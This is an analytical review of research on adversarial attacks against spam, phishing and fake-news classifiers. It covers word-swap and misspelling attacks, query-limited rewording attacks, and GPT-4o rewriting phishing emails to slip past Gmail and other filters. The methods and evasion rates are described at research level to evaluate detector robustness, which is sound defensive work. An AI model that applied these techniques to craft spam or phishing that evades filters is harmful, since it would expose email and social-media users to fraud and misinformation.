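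Lei and colleagues prove the same property for a recurrent network, but only if its hidden state is a single number, its weights on that number are positive, and its activation function also has diminishing returns. The LSTM they attacked has 512 hidden units. The theorems might help explain why greedy search works, but they don't cover the networks in the experiments.

Submodularity can fail in larger models. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, using a BERT model that classifies film reviews. One swap raised the wrong label's probability by 2.92 millionths when made alone, but by 4.77 millionths when made after another swap. These increases are tiny, but a single case of increasing returns violates submodularity. Liu and colleagues propose a search that can also undo or exchange earlier swaps,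 and prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require submodularity. Plain greedy search consistently had lower success rates in their experiments.

How much accuracy falls probably depends on the task. When Yoo and colleagues tested several search methods with the same candidate replacements, greedy search fooled BERT on 39.5% of Yelp reviews. Beam search, which keeps the eight best versions at each step instead of one, fooled it on 42.7%. The most successful method, which evolves a population of 60 versions, reached 47.2% but needed about 25 times as many queries as greedy search. Accuracy figures from greedy attacks are therefore probably somewhat too favourable to the classifiers, because an attacker willing to make more queries would find successful rewordings that greedy search missed.

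### What sentence paraphrasing added

Lei and colleagues also reran the greedy word attack from 2018 on their own models. They used their own list of replacements but kept the original limit of replacing at most 50% of the words.

| Collection and model | Clean accuracy | After the 2018 word attack (rerun) | After sentence and word paraphrasing | Accuracy gap for paraphrasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
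| trec07p, LSTM | 99.7% | 37.6% | 31.1% | 68.6 |
| trec07p, word CNN | 99.1% | 63.5% | 48.6% | 50.5 |
| News, LSTM | 93.3% | 22.8% | 16.5% | 76.8 |
| News, word CNN | 93.1% | 70.5% | 35.4% | 57.7 |

Three of the four rerun figures are within about 2 points of the 2018 results. The fourth, for the LSTM on news, is 22.8%, compared with 37.0% in 2018.

The CNN was again more robust than the LSTM on both tasks, even though the LSTM now had slightly higher clean accuracy on trec07p, a reversal from the 2018 study. The CNN did not keep this advantage on Yelp reviews, where its accuracy fell to 23.1% and the LSTM's to 30.0%.

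The new attack did more damage in all four cases. Lei and colleagues emphasise that it did so with fewer word replacements, but comparing the caps on replacements (20% for the new attack and 50% for the 2018 attack) doesn't show which attack changes a text less. The new attack could also paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences in an email, and rewriting a sentence can change most of its words. In a 20-sentence email, it could rewrite 12 sentences and then replace a fifth of the words. The 2018 attack typically replaced far fewer words than its cap allowed.

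Some of the improvement came from the word stage. With sentence paraphrasing turned off and a 20% cap on changed words, the gradient-guided search fooled the CNN on 45.4% of news articles and 45.3% of emails. Under the same cap, the 2018 search fooled it on 28.4% and 24.9%. The complete attack succeeded on 62.0% of news articles and 51.0% of trec07p emails, so sentence paraphrasing seems to have added about 17 points on news but only about 6 on spam.

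The experiment may exaggerate the advantage of the gradient-guided search. The researchers left 5% dropout on during testing, which is unusual, so the CNN could give the same text a slightly different score each time. They acknowledge that this noise can hide the effect of a single swap, while the combined effect of five is easier to detect. Yoo and colleagues tested a simpler gradient method that changes one word at a time. It needed far fewer queries than greedy search (55 against 810) but succeeded less often (33.2% against 39.5%).

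Some of the successful paraphrases may also work because of how the software splits text into words. In the burger article, one edit changed "Well, that's a new one" to "Okay, that 's a new one", with an extra space before the "'s". Lei and colleagues note that adding or deleting a space sometimes made a tremendous difference to the classifier's output. A filter that tidied up spacing before classifying would remove that weakness with almost no extra work, but they don't report how much of the accuracy gap is due to spacing.

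The choice of permitted replacements can matter more than any of these details. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same BERT model and Yelp reviews, changing only the source of substitutes. The search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews when it used neighbours from a vector space, and on 93.2% when it used HowNet, a database that groups words by their basic units of meaning. A model's adversarial accuracy could therefore be very different under a different list of allowed edits.

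### Did spam filters hold up better than fake-news classifiers?

The researchers behind the 2018 paper concluded that spam is harder to attack than fake news because it is easier to classify. Success rates are the fairest way to check this, since clean accuracy was higher on spam:

| Attack and model | Success rate on trec07p | Success rate on news | Success rate on news, 2021 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
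| Word swaps, naive Bayes | 84.4% | 90.1% | 43.8% |
| Word swaps, LSTM | 59.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% |
| Word swaps, word CNN | 35.3% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
| Sentences and words, LSTM | 68.8% | 82.3% | not tested |
| Sentences and words, word CNN | 51.0% | 62.0% | not tested |

The word-swap results give only weak support for the claim. In the 2018 figures, naive Bayes did a little better on spam than on news, the LSTM did about equally well on both, and the CNN did worse on spam. With the 2021 news figures, both naive Bayes and the CNN look much weaker on spam than on news. However, the attack on spam had no fluency limit, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

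The results from Lei and colleagues are better evidence. Both of their models held up 11 to 14 points better on spam than on fake news, even though the attack could paraphrase three times as large a share of the sentences in an email as in a news article.

The explanation that spam is easier to classify is plausible. A typical spam email contains several signs that it is spam, so the attacker has to disguise more of them before the score crosses the threshold. The trec07p training set also has about 68,000 emails, compared with 5,300 news articles, so fewer words should look informative by chance.

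But the amount of training data can't be the main factor. The same studies attacked models trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews, far more texts than either of the other collections has. In 2018, adversarial accuracy on Yelp was 9.0% for naive Bayes, 24.0% for the LSTM and 39.0% for the word CNN, none higher than the same model's accuracy on news. A few opinion words make a review positive or negative, so perhaps an attacker has less to disguise. Data may matter more for the character CNN, which has nine layers to train and kept 53.0% accuracy on Yelp but only 11.0% on news.

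### Do the altered texts fool other models?

A spammer who can't query a provider's filter tens of thousands of times needs altered emails that transfer, meaning they fool a model other than the one used to create them. The 2018 study and its 2021 successor tested transfer only on Yelp reviews, so they don't measure how well altered spam or fake news transfers.

In the 2021 version's figures for the reviews, texts altered to fool one model lowered that model's accuracy by 44 to 62 points, but lowered the other three models' accuracy by only 4 to 14 points. For example, texts altered to fool the LSTM lowered the word CNN's accuracy from 94.2% to 85.2%. The 2018 version reported a much larger drop, to 64%, for the CNN on texts altered to fool the LSTM. The 2021 figures are probably more reliable, because each model's results on its own altered texts match the main results in the 2021 version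 but not in the 2018 version.

If spam behaves like restaurant reviews, an attack developed on a home-made copy of a filter would lose most of its effect on the real one. A drop of a few points in accuracy could still help someone who sends millions of emails. It is also unclear whether results for these small networks carry over to transformers, which neither study attacked. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* tests one, a compact version of BERT called DistilBERT, and five other deep-learning models on trec07p and two other email collections.

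## How do newer spam filters hold up against edited and machine-written email?

A neural spam filter that classifies almost every ordinary test email correctly can lose more than half its accuracy when someone misspells a few well-chosen words. The evidence on machine-written email is more mixed. Filters sometimes do badly on it even when nobody is trying to fool them, but in one careful test, standard detectors caught phishing emails that language models had rewritten as often as those that people wrote.

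### Misspelling the words that matter

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) describe an attack called DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It exploits the "unknown" placeholder that word-based networks use for any word outside their vocabulary. Changing "Artist" to "Artsit" hides the word from the filter, though a person can still read it.

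The attack first works out which words matter most. For word $i$ in an email of $n$ words, it combines two differences in the filter's score $F$:

$$\big[F(x_1,\dots,x_i) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\big] + \lambda\,\big[F(x_i,\dots,x_n) - F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)\big]$$

The left bracket is the change in score from adding the word to everything before it. The right bracket is the change from adding it to everything after it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this second change. The attack then swaps, replaces, adds or deletes a letter in each of the highest-scoring words. This takes about 300 queries for an email of 149 words, the average length in the test. The 2018 synonym search could need 60,000 queries for an email of 200 words.

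Gao and colleagues misspelled 20 words per email in a small part of Enron-Spam, which cut the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM from 98.84% to 39.96% and that of an ordinary LSTM from 99.10% to 44.79%. In a later version of the paper, they used the full corpus and allowed at most 30 character edits per email. One variant of the attack, which scored each word using only the words after it, cut accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%. That is a drop of 70.6 percentage points, or 73% of the original accuracy, which is the figure they report.

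Even misspelling randomly chosen words in the full corpus cut accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%. On the seven other collections tested, which include news stories and product reviews, random misspellings never lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. A likely explanation is that spam was already full of disguised words and random strings, so the filter had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of spam. If so, many of the new errors were legitimate emails that the filter began to flag, which doesn't help a spammer. The published accuracy figures don't separate these errors from missed spam.

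A CNN that reads characters has no fixed vocabulary that a misspelled word could be missing from, and it held up much better. At worst, DeepWordBug reduced its accuracy on Enron-Spam from 95.6% to 75.4%. An attack that used the network's gradients reduced it to 69.0%.

### Six filters and three ways of choosing words

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can tested more filters and more kinds of edit in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. Their six models were an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer (which learns how much weight to give each word), a CNN, a plain fully connected network, a transformer trained from scratch, and DistilBERT. DistilBERT, a 2019 model, had already been trained on a large body of general text before they fine-tuned it on email.

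They chose which words to edit in three ways:

- **Spam weights:** give the LSTM each word alone, as if it were a one-word email, and record the spam score. This takes one query per word and produces a list that works for any email.
- **Replace-one:** replace each word of an email in turn with the unknown placeholder and see how much the LSTM's output changes. This took hours.
- **Attention weights:** read off how much weight the attention layer gives each word. The researchers call all their attacks black-box, but a spammer would need a model's internals for this one.

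The attacks then edit the most spam-like words in spam and the least spam-like words in legitimate mail. They use the same lists against all six filters, so spam weights and replace-one are transfer attacks on every model except the LSTM.

On Enron-Spam, the edits covered 3% of the corpus. These are the accuracies when spam weights determined the choice of words:

| Model | Clean | Unknown placeholder | Word deleted | Letters inserted | Synonym |
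|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56% | 55.38% | 65.35% | 64.43% | 96.34% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08% | 76.32% | 80.49% | 79.88% | 97.42% |
| CNN | 98.90% | 88.82% | 77.58% | 77.11% | 97.14% |
| Fully connected | 98.40% | 81.08% | 79.58% | 79.36% | 96.83% |
| Transformer | 97.17% | 85.60% | 85.66% | 85.41% | 96.57% |
| DistilBERT | 97.31% | 55.38% | 81.26% | 63.67% | 93.82% |

How the attacker chooses the words matters at least as much as the edit. With the unknown placeholder, the LSTM's accuracy was 86.67% when the attacker chose words by attention weights instead of spam weights, and 82.47% when the attacker chose them by replace-one. DistilBERT kept about 90% with either method. But spam weights weren't always the strongest, since replace-one hurt the CNN and the fully connected network more, reducing their accuracy to 81.17% and 74.88%.

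For the five models other than DistilBERT, inserting letters into a word did about as much harm as deleting it, and the two results never differed by more than a point. The software probably dropped any word it didn't recognise, so misspelling a word had the same effect as removing it. DistilBERT instead breaks unfamiliar words into fragments and processes those. Its training on ordinary text didn't protect it against heavy misspelling, and it scored far worse with garbled words (63.67%) than with missing ones (81.26%).

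This also makes DistilBERT's 55.38% figure for the unknown placeholder somewhat artificial, since a spammer can't type the placeholder and a misspelling wouldn't produce it in this model. The 63.67% figure for inserted letters is closer to what a spammer could achieve.

### Why synonyms did so little

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the LSTM's score by only 2.2 points here, whereas the 2018 synonym search lowered an LSTM's score by 59.3 points on trec07p. One reason is that the software's list had no synonym for many of the chosen words, so it left them unchanged. Antonyms had even less effect, leaving the LSTM at 98.24%. Replacing words with their opposites should change an email a good deal, so the attack can't have replaced many.

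The larger reason is probably that the attack chose which word to replace but took a synonym without checking whether it lowered the filter's score or whether another would work better. The 2018 attack did search for the most damaging swaps, and without that search its synonyms barely affected the LSTM either. So the 96.34% measures how well a filter copes with ordinary variation in wording, and it does not show that newer filters resist synonym attacks.

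Most synonyms of a suspicious word are a little suspicious too, so an attacker replacing the word has to search for a less suspicious one. Deleting the word or replacing it with a placeholder requires no such search, because either edit completely removes the word's contribution.

### Did the spam get through?

It is hard to tell from these results whether the attacks would help a spammer, because the paper's interpretation of false positives conflicts with its definition of recall. After the unknown-placeholder attack, the table for the LSTM lists 3,006 "false positives" and 3 "false negatives". Hotoğlu and colleagues interpret the false positives as spam that got through, the reverse of the usual meaning. This makes sense, since the attack hid the suspicious words in spam. But the 99.91% recall they report would then be the share of legitimate mail that the filter passed, while they define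 recall as the share of spam it caught.

According to the paper's text, 93% of the spam reached the inbox. But if the table's labels have their usual meaning, almost no spam got through, and the filter instead flagged 93% of the legitimate mail. The text's interpretation seems more likely for the word attacks, but only the total accuracy is safe to use.

In their sentence attacks, Hotoğlu and colleagues added a typical legitimate sentence to each spam email, a typical spam sentence to each legitimate email, or both. Adding legitimate sentences to spam hardly affected the transformer, which kept 96.26% accuracy, but adding spam sentences to legitimate mail reduced its accuracy to 56.03%. The LSTM showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, at 98.43% and 86.40% respectively. Spammers are more likely to use the first edit, which had little effect, because they want spam to look legitimate and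 can seldom add sentences to other people's mail.

Some rows in the sentence results also repeat the same four counts, including two for the LSTM with attention, so the finding that this model copes best with added sentences may come from a copying error.

Because trec07p is so much larger than the other two corpora, the researchers edited only 0.3% of its words, a tenth of the share they edited in the others. The attacks did less damage on trec07p, but with so few edits, this is weak evidence that filters trained on it are more robust. The researchers expect that editing more words would lower accuracy further.

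They also acknowledge that they couldn't easily verify whether an altered email was still spam. If an attack deletes the words that made a message an advertisement, a filter that classifies the result as legitimate may be correct.

### Unfamiliar mail can fool a filter without an attack

As a fourth level of attack, Hotoğlu and colleagues gave the Enron-trained filters 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. The legitimate ones included thank-you notes, job rejections and project updates. DistilBERT scored 71.0%, and the other five models scored between 32.2% and 45.6%.

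This is distribution shift, because nobody altered these emails to fool the filters or tested them against a filter's score. The scores are still remarkably low, given that a coin toss would get 50%. Each of the five weaker models misclassified more than 92% of one class, so the patterns they had learned from Enron-Spam usually produced the wrong label for that class in the new mail.

The uncertainty about error labels also affects this result. If the filters misclassified spam, GPT-3.5 wrote spam that nearly always got past them. If they misclassified legitimate mail, it may be because the emails lacked the names of Enron's staff and projects, which are a strong sign of legitimate mail in the training data. The test had no control group of new emails by human writers, so it can't show how much of the drop came from machine authorship and how much from using mail unrelated to Enron.

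DistilBERT's advantage probably comes from its earlier training on general text. The researchers also credit its transformer architecture, but the transformer they trained from scratch scored only 39.6%.

Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, separated the two possible causes. They used DataPhish 2025, a collection in which each of 3,075 original emails appears in four versions, one by a person and three by language models. They trained detectors on older public collections and set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of the legitimate mail in the older collection. Then they counted how much legitimate mail the detectors flagged in DataPhish:

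| Source of the older legitimate mail | Word-count model | Embedding model | CyberCane |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin corpus | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| CEAS 2008 (broad email traffic) | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam (a linguistics mailing list) | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

The word-count and embedding models are both logistic regressions. An embedding is a single vector that a neural network computes for a whole email. CyberCane, the researchers' own system, scores an email by its similarity to known phishing emails and uses legitimate mail only to set the threshold.

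With the SpamAssassin corpus, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the expected 100. With Ling-Spam, the embedding model flagged nearly everything, probably because it had learned to recognise linguistics.

The detectors still caught between 93.7% and 100% of the phishing and nearly always scored phishing emails higher than legitimate ones, but their thresholds were wrong for the new mail. CyberCane had fewer false alarms but caught less phishing, 86.4% with the SpamAssassin corpus against 99.7% for the embedding model.

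New benchmarks can also make detectors look better than they are. An earlier version of Hakim and colleagues' work split DataPhish at random, so 96% of the test emails had another version of the same original in the training data. Their earlier system caught 99.1% of the phishing emails overall, but only 82.1% of those with no other version in the training data. The results above come from a split that keeps all versions of an email together.

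### What rephrasing does to Gmail and other deployed filters

The studies so far all attacked filters that researchers had built themselves. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) sent emails through three filters that people use: Gmail's, the commercial product Proofpoint and the open-source program SpamAssassin. They took 600 phishing emails from a public collection and told GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to rewrite them to get past detectors, using a calmer and more professional tone. In one version of the test, they also gave GPT-4o three worked examples.

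| Filter | Original emails missed (of 600) | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |
| Linear SVM | 45 | 67 | 179 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |

With the worked examples, the share of phishing emails that Gmail missed rose from 1.8% to 19.5%, a large increase for emails written without feedback from Gmail's filter. All three deployed filters still caught more than three quarters of the emails and did better than the researchers' own word-based models.

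The paper's recall percentages differ slightly from what these counts imply, because its table seems to swap the numbers of correctly classified phishing and legitimate emails.

Part of the increase may come from the emails being new rather than better written. The originals came from a public collection, so a deployed filter could have already processed the same text, as happened with the control email of Heiding and colleagues. The experiment didn't include new phishing emails by human writers, which would have been a fair control. It also didn't test whether people would respond to the rewritten emails as often as to the originals.

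The emails were also short, at most 350 characters, and the researchers sent them from their own setup. Google says Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, a figure that Hotoğlu and colleagues repeat. That figure covers all the mail Gmail receives, including mail from senders with terrible reputations, so it isn't comparable with a test that mainly varies the wording.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

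Hakim and colleagues found that machine rewriting had almost no effect on detection. They trained detectors on the human-written emails in DataPhish and tested them on machine-written versions of other emails. Both the training and test sets included legitimate mail from the same collection. As a control, they also tested the detectors on human-written emails.

| Detector | Phishing caught, human-written | Phishing caught, machine-written |
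|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Embeddings, nearest neighbours | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| CyberCane | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Word counts, similarity to known phishing only | 44.0% | 27.2% |

No detector flagged more than 1.2% of the legitimate mail. A logistic regression on word counts did slightly better on machine-written phishing than on human-written phishing. A similar model missed 140 of 600 rewritten emails in Afane and colleagues' tests.

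The instructions to the language model probably explain much of the difference. Afane and colleagues asked for emails that would evade detectors and showed the model what a successful one looked like. Machine authorship alone doesn't seem to help an email evade detection much, because a rewrite that only changes the wording keeps the request, the pretext and most of the pressure on the reader, which a trained detector can still pick up.

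The last row of the table suggests another reason. A detector that only compares an email's words with those of known phishing emails lost more than a third of its already poor recall. Deployed filters presumably do some such matching, since it is an easy way to stop a campaign that sends one text to many people. Rewriting would weaken this part of a filter the most.

Adding text still works against some newer detectors. Hakim and colleagues tested a modern version of the good-word attack on CyberCane, appending legitimate text to each phishing email until it was twice as long. An embedding of the whole email blends the two halves, so the email looks less like phishing. CyberCane's recall fell from 86.4% to 51.7% when its threshold was set using the SpamAssassin corpus, and from 78.4% to 24.9% with CEAS. When they changed the system to score each stretch of about 500 characters separately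 and use the most suspicious score, recall under the same padding was 71.7% with the SpamAssassin threshold and 64.1% with the CEAS threshold.

### Language models as filters

A language model that classifies email by its meaning should be harder to fool with misspellings or good words, but the evidence is patchy and most of the models tested are old.

*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) tests the oldest of these models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), both small by today's standards. Tang and Li fine-tuned them on Enron-Spam, Ling-Spam and a set of text messages. They looked for words that occur only in legitimate mail and that most affected a linear SVM, then inserted those words into spam. They also wrote sentences around the words, because they expected a bare list to have less effect on a model that understands context.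 They report that both models were vulnerable.

The set-up made the models easier to attack, however, because they read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. If a spammer puts 20 tokens of harmless text at the start, the model reads only 12 tokens of the spam. Much of this vulnerability could disappear in a filter that reads the whole email.

Tang and Li also train a model on one collection and test it on another, which they call a "data poisoning" attack. They don't corrupt the training data, so this test measures distribution shift, as the test on GPT-3.5 emails does.

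In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), Salman, Basta and two colleagues tested larger models, released in 2023 and 2024, on text messages. Their attacks changed one character in common spam keywords, added spaces, or inserted look-alike or invisible characters, much like the hidden characters Cisco Talos found in real phishing. The attacks left links and phone numbers unchanged, so the messages would still have worked as spam. The researchers concluded that most of the models resisted these edits and that fine-tuning made the models considerably more robust.

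Their accuracy figures need care, because a model can appear to improve under attack. The clean test set contained 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, but the attacked messages all came from 300 pieces of spam. Accuracy on the attacked set is therefore just the share of spam that the model catches. These are the results without worked examples or fine-tuning, and the change that would appear if an attack had no effect whatsoever:

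| Model | Clean accuracy | Share of spam caught | Apparent change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 72.1% | 98.4% | +26.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 80.4% | 97.4% | +17.0 |
| Mixtral, 8 × 7 billion | 87.4% | 92.0% | +4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 85.7% | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek, 236 billion | 91.9% | 84.6% | −7.3 |

Llama 2 labelled more than half of the legitimate messages as spam, so it is bound to do well on a test that contains only spam. GPT-4 flagged only 0.2% of legitimate messages, and the same comparison would make it look vulnerable. The right baseline for each model is its result on the same 300 messages before the edits.

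Salman and Basta expected larger models to be more accurate and more robust. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was the most accurate model, but Mistral, the smallest, was more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Worked examples and fine-tuning helped at least as much as size. Examples raised GPT-4's accuracy to 97.18%, and fine-tuning raised Mixtral's from 87.43% to 98.61%.

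Afane and colleagues allow a direct comparison between language models and deployed filters. They ran both on 400 scam emails, mostly offers of large sums of money, and on GPT-4o's rewritten versions:

| Filter | Original emails missed (of 400) | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | 1 | 27 | 24 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 19 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 28 | 35 |
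| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 34 | 37 |
| Gmail | 4 | 49 | 51 |
| SpamAssassin | 4 | 43 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 46 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 76 | 89 |

The better language models missed fewer rewritten emails than Gmail did, but none beat Proofpoint on the emails rewritten with examples. GPT-4o missed 35 scams that it had rewritten itself, up from one before the rewriting. When Llama 3 explained its verdicts on a few emails, it classed some as phishing because they tried to create urgency, and accepted rewritten versions because they didn't. This is the same weakness a word-based filter has, since an email can ask for a password without sounding urgent.

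All the language models in that table date from 2022 to 2024. The newest models in these studies are Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, from December 2024, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. Hakim and colleagues tested both on DataPhish without any training examples. Llama 3.3 caught 83.7% of the phishing and flagged 0.2% of legitimate mail. The newer and larger gpt-oss-120b caught 56.4% of the phishing and flagged 0.7% of legitimate mail when its threshold came from the SpamAssassin corpus.

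Both models may have raised so few false alarms because they didn't have to learn what legitimate mail looks like from an old corpus. With the threshold set on Ling-Spam, gpt-oss-120b flagged 1.3% of the legitimate mail, while the embedding model flagged 93.6%. But Llama 3.3 cost about $64 per million emails and took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 seconds for CyberCane on a local machine.

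## How do newer fake-news detectors hold up against rewritten articles?

An attacker who can make thousands of attempts per article can change nearly every label assigned by most of the detectors in these studies. With only 50 attempts, which is closer to what a social media platform would allow, the best attack on BERT changed the label of 30% of long news articles. Using a language model to rewrite articles in a different style, without querying the detector, cut F1 scores by 3 to 38 points. Detectors that use only the text do even worse when someone changes the facts in a real article but keeps its style, and many then do little better than guessing.

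### TextFooler on long articles

TextFooler, the word-replacement attack from 2020, starts by deleting each word of an article, one at a time, to measure how much the victim model's score changes. It then goes through the words from most to least important and tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each. A synonym must be the same part of speech as the original word, and a separate model must score the new text as close in meaning to the original. The attack stops when a replacement changes the label.

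Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ran it on 1,000 articles from the Kaggle competition set:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Words changed | Queries per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word CNN | 96.7% | 15.9% | 80.8 | 11.0% | 3,367 |
| LSTM | 94.0% | 16.4% | 77.6 | 10.1% | 3,343 |
| BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 78.5 | 11.7% | 4,403 |

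BERT did only slightly better than the two older kinds of network. The attack on BERT changed about 100 words in an article of average length. The human judges in the study rated altered film reviews and short sentence pairs, so their ratings don't show whether a news story with 100 replaced words still reads like journalism.

No model kept more than 13.6% accuracy on the paper's four other classification tasks. Jin and colleagues also found it easy to alter a real article so that the model classified it as fake, but much harder to make a fake article pass as real. The table combines the two directions, so it probably understates how well the models caught disguised fake news.

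The clean accuracies are odd. All three models reached 99.9% on the full test set of about 2,000 articles, which means about two errors each. The LSTM's 94.0% on a random half of that set would mean 60 errors, more than it made on the full set, so something else about the two tests must have differed.

### Scoring an attack by how little it changes

It is hard to choose an edit budget that suits both a single sentence and a long article. The BODEGA benchmark of Przybyła and colleagues sets no limit. It gives each altered text $x'$ a score that falls as the text moves further from the original $x$:

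$$\text{score}(x, x') = C \times M \times \left(1 - \frac{d(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}\right)$$

$C$ is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. $M$ is a score from 0 to 1 for similarity in meaning, computed with a language model trained to compare sentences. The last factor measures similarity in spelling, where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that separate the two texts and $|x|$ is the length of a text in characters. The benchmark reports the average over all the texts, including those the attack failed on.

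The four tasks are recognising articles from hyperpartisan news sites, finding propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against Wikipedia passages, and spotting rumours in Twitter threads. The attacker can see the victim model's numerical score and query the model without limit.

Of the eight attacks in the original tests, BERT-ATTACK did best on news articles. It replaces important words with words suggested by BERT to fit the context. On average across four victim models, it changed 90% of the labels, scored 0.56 and used 910 queries per article. DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack from the previous section, altered less than 1% of the characters but changed only 33% of the labels. A paraphrasing attack changed the second-highest share of labels, 82%, but scored 0.00 because its output hardly resembled the original articles.

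These percentages count every change of label, including changes from a wrong label to the right one, so they aren't attack success rates. The difference matters here because the victim models weren't very good at recognising hyperpartisan news, with F1 scores of only 0.71 to 0.78. Przybyła and colleagues therefore also ran targeted tests, using only non-credible texts that the model had correctly flagged.

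### Are larger models harder to fool?

The victim models were an LSTM, BERT and two versions of Gemma, a language model that Google released in 2024. This is the score of the best attack on each in the targeted tests, where a lower score means a more robust model:

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
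| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was more robust than both versions of Gemma on three of the four tasks, though it is far smaller. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that smaller models may be a better choice where people have a reason to attack them.

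That advice goes further than the results support. In the tests that counted every change of label, the larger Gemma was harder to fool than BERT on news (0.45 versus 0.60) and propaganda (0.44 versus 0.50), and about equally hard on rumours. It also did much better than BERT on long news articles in the targeted tests, where the best attack needed about 2,300 queries per article against Gemma and 750 against BERT. The researchers also trained the models differently. They fine-tuned BERT in the usual way, but saved computing power on Gemma by training only a small set of added parameters and storing its weights at reduced precision. The results do show that larger models weren't reliably more robust.

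### What changes when the attacker gets only 50 queries?

Six teams tried to improve on these attacks in a BODEGA-based shared task at the CheckThat! 2024 evaluation lab. The organisers, Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, added a fifth task on COVID-19 misinformation and a third victim model, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They trained RoBERTa partly on texts altered by BERT-ATTACK and revealed it only a week before the deadline.

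For the long news articles, the two leading teams compare with BERT-ATTACK as follows. Each cell gives the share of labels changed, then the BODEGA score:

| Attack | LSTM | BERT | Adversarially trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 98%, 0.64 | 96%, 0.60 | 67%, 0.38 |
| OpenFact | 97%, 0.89 | 100%, 0.91 | 99%, 0.83 |
| TextTrojaners | 100%, 0.91 | 100%, 0.85 | 100%, 0.67 |

The model trained against one attack resisted it but offered almost no protection from the new attacks by two teams, OpenFact and TextTrojaners. Both teams replaced words in the articles. OpenFact combined several existing attacks, so that if one failed, the next was tried. TextTrojaners explored many combinations of replacements at once, which took an average of 4,328 queries per article against BERT.

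A platform would notice somebody submitting 4,328 versions of one article. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, estimate that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user, so they allowed 50 queries per text. Their attack, TREPAT, uses a language model to suggest rewordings:

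1. It splits the article into sentences or shorter phrases, and the language model rewords each one in several ways.
2. It breaks each rewording into separate small changes. Rewording one sentence about food prices, for example, gave "rise of" to "surge in" and "discontent" to "unease".
3. It applies the changes in different combinations, always continuing from the five versions that have lowered the victim model's confidence the most.

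A simpler version skips the last two steps and uses the complete rewordings. With 50 queries, the attacks changed these shares of labels on the news articles, which average 709 words:

| Attack | LSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-ATTACK, words in random order | 15.3% | 11.0% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| TREPAT, complete rewordings | 43.3% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
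| TREPAT, small changes | 20.8% | 18.5% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

BERT-ATTACK fails completely when limited to 50 queries because it uses them all testing words one at a time, before it has changed anything. It changed 96% of BERT's labels when it had no query limit. In these tests, a limit on submissions therefore protects a detector more than any difference between the models.

Newer fake-news detectors can still be fooled by rewritten articles. The TREPAT attack, when it reworded texts completely, succeeded often enough to be useful to someone with many articles to post, and the rewordings had an average similarity in meaning to the originals of about 0.9. Against the smaller Gemma model, replacing words in random order changed more labels than TREPAT did, but the similarity was only 0.67. Two linguists also compared altered texts from TREPAT and the best competing attack without knowing which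 was which. For news articles, they judged that TREPAT's version preserved meaning better 75% of the time, though the sample had only 44 articles.

Even in the 50-query test, TREPAT has an advantage over a real attacker because it uses the detector's numerical score to choose which changes to keep, while someone posting to a platform learns only whether the post stayed up. Przybyła and colleagues kept the score partly so that their program would be of little use to real attackers.

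### Fake news in the style of CNN

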